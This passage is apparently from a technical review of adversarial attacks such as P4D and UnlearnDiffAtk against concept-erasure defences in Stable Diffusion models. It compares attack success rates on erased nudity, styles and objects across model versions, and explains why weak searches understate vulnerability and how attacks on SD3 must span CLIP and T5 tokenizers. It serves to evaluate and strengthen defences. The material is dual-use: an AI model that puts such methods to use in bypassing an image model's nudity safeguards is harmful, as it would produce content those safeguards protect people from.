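| UCE | 93.62% | 94.17% | 79.58% | 50.49% |
| STEREO | 45.77% | 3.88% | 14.08% | 0.00% |

Reused prompts can explain most of these gaps, but the models differ too. STEREO's FID was 25.96 in one paper and 18.27 in the other, so Sun and colleagues may have tested a more heavily edited version. ESD allows a better comparison because its FID was nearly the same in both papers, and UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against it fell by 46 points.

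TRCE has no explicit defence against these attacks, yet P4D's success rate against it was zero, lower than against STEREO, which was designed to resist them. TRCE's low scores may reflect real robustness, but a fixed set of prompts can't show that. The same is true of ActErase. Testing it properly would require computing gradients with the overwriting in place. The overwritten activations no longer depend on the prompt, so they pass back no gradient, but the others still do.

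### Newer models

Most of these results concern Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, and robustness on one version doesn't guarantee it on another. When Li and colleagues applied AEGIS to Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder and training data, P4D's success rate on nudity rose from 12.06 to 35.92 percent and UnlearnDiffAtk's from 8.45 to 26.76. For Van Gogh's style, UnlearnDiffAtk's rate rose from 12 to 28 percent.

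They suggest that concepts are more entangled in version 2.1 and therefore harder to remove, and write that every method was less robust there for Van Gogh's style and churches. Their figures contain exceptions, including UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against AdvUnlearn on churches, which fell from 58 percent on version 1.4 to 44 percent on version 2.1. A simpler possible explanation for AEGIS's lower robustness on version 2.1 is that researchers had tuned it on version 1.4.

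ActErase also runs on SDXL, a larger model with two text encoders, and on Stable Diffusion 3. It reduced the nudity rate from 7.04 to 0.43 percent on SDXL and from 7.14 to 0.34 percent on Stable Diffusion 3. These rates appear to come from ordinary I2P prompts, because the corresponding rate for version 1.5, 14.14 percent, equals its 665 detections divided by the 4,703 prompts. They therefore show that the erasure works in normal use, but not whether it withstands attacks.

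A hard-prompt attack on Stable Diffusion 3 needs a loss adapted to flow matching, and it also has to work across two tokenizers, because the model encodes prompts with both CLIP and the language model T5. A search over CLIP's tokens has to convert each candidate to text and tokenize it again for T5. Changing one CLIP token may therefore change several T5 tokens, or change them in ways the gradient did not predict. If an attack that searches only CLIP's tokens gets a weak result, the cause might be this mismatch rather than good erasure.

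### Low scores from weak searches

Apart from detector errors, an attack's success rate is a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, because a better search could find more prompts that work. The success rate against AdvUnlearn's Van Gogh model rose from 2.8 to 33.0 percent when a different attack was used on the same model.

Even P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk can give very different success rates against the same model. Their rates on nudity were similar in the AdvUnlearn paper, but for churches erased with ScissorHands, Li and colleagues report 6 percent under UnlearnDiffAtk and 32 percent under P4D. Testing with UnlearnDiffAtk alone would have made that model look about five times as safe. When a paper gives both rates, the higher one is the better guide to the model's vulnerability.

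A larger test doesn't solve this. If an attack fails on all of 101 prompts, the true success rate of *that attack* on similar prompts is probably below 3 percent. The calculation doesn't cover prompts that the attack couldn't have found.

A low score still shows that a particular attack, run with a particular amount of compute, no longer works, which matters if people are likely to use that attack. Scores from the same search can also be used to rank two defences, if the search suits both equally well. A low score is stronger evidence of erasure if the tester has shown that the search can find a solution when one exists. The text-encoder version of AdvUnlearn allows this check for soft prompts, because the original encoder's output is a known solution for every concept. Beerens and colleagues' search passed the check for four of their five concepts but failed more than half the time on parachutes,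 so a similar score for parachutes on an unfamiliar defence would be poor evidence that the concept had been erased.
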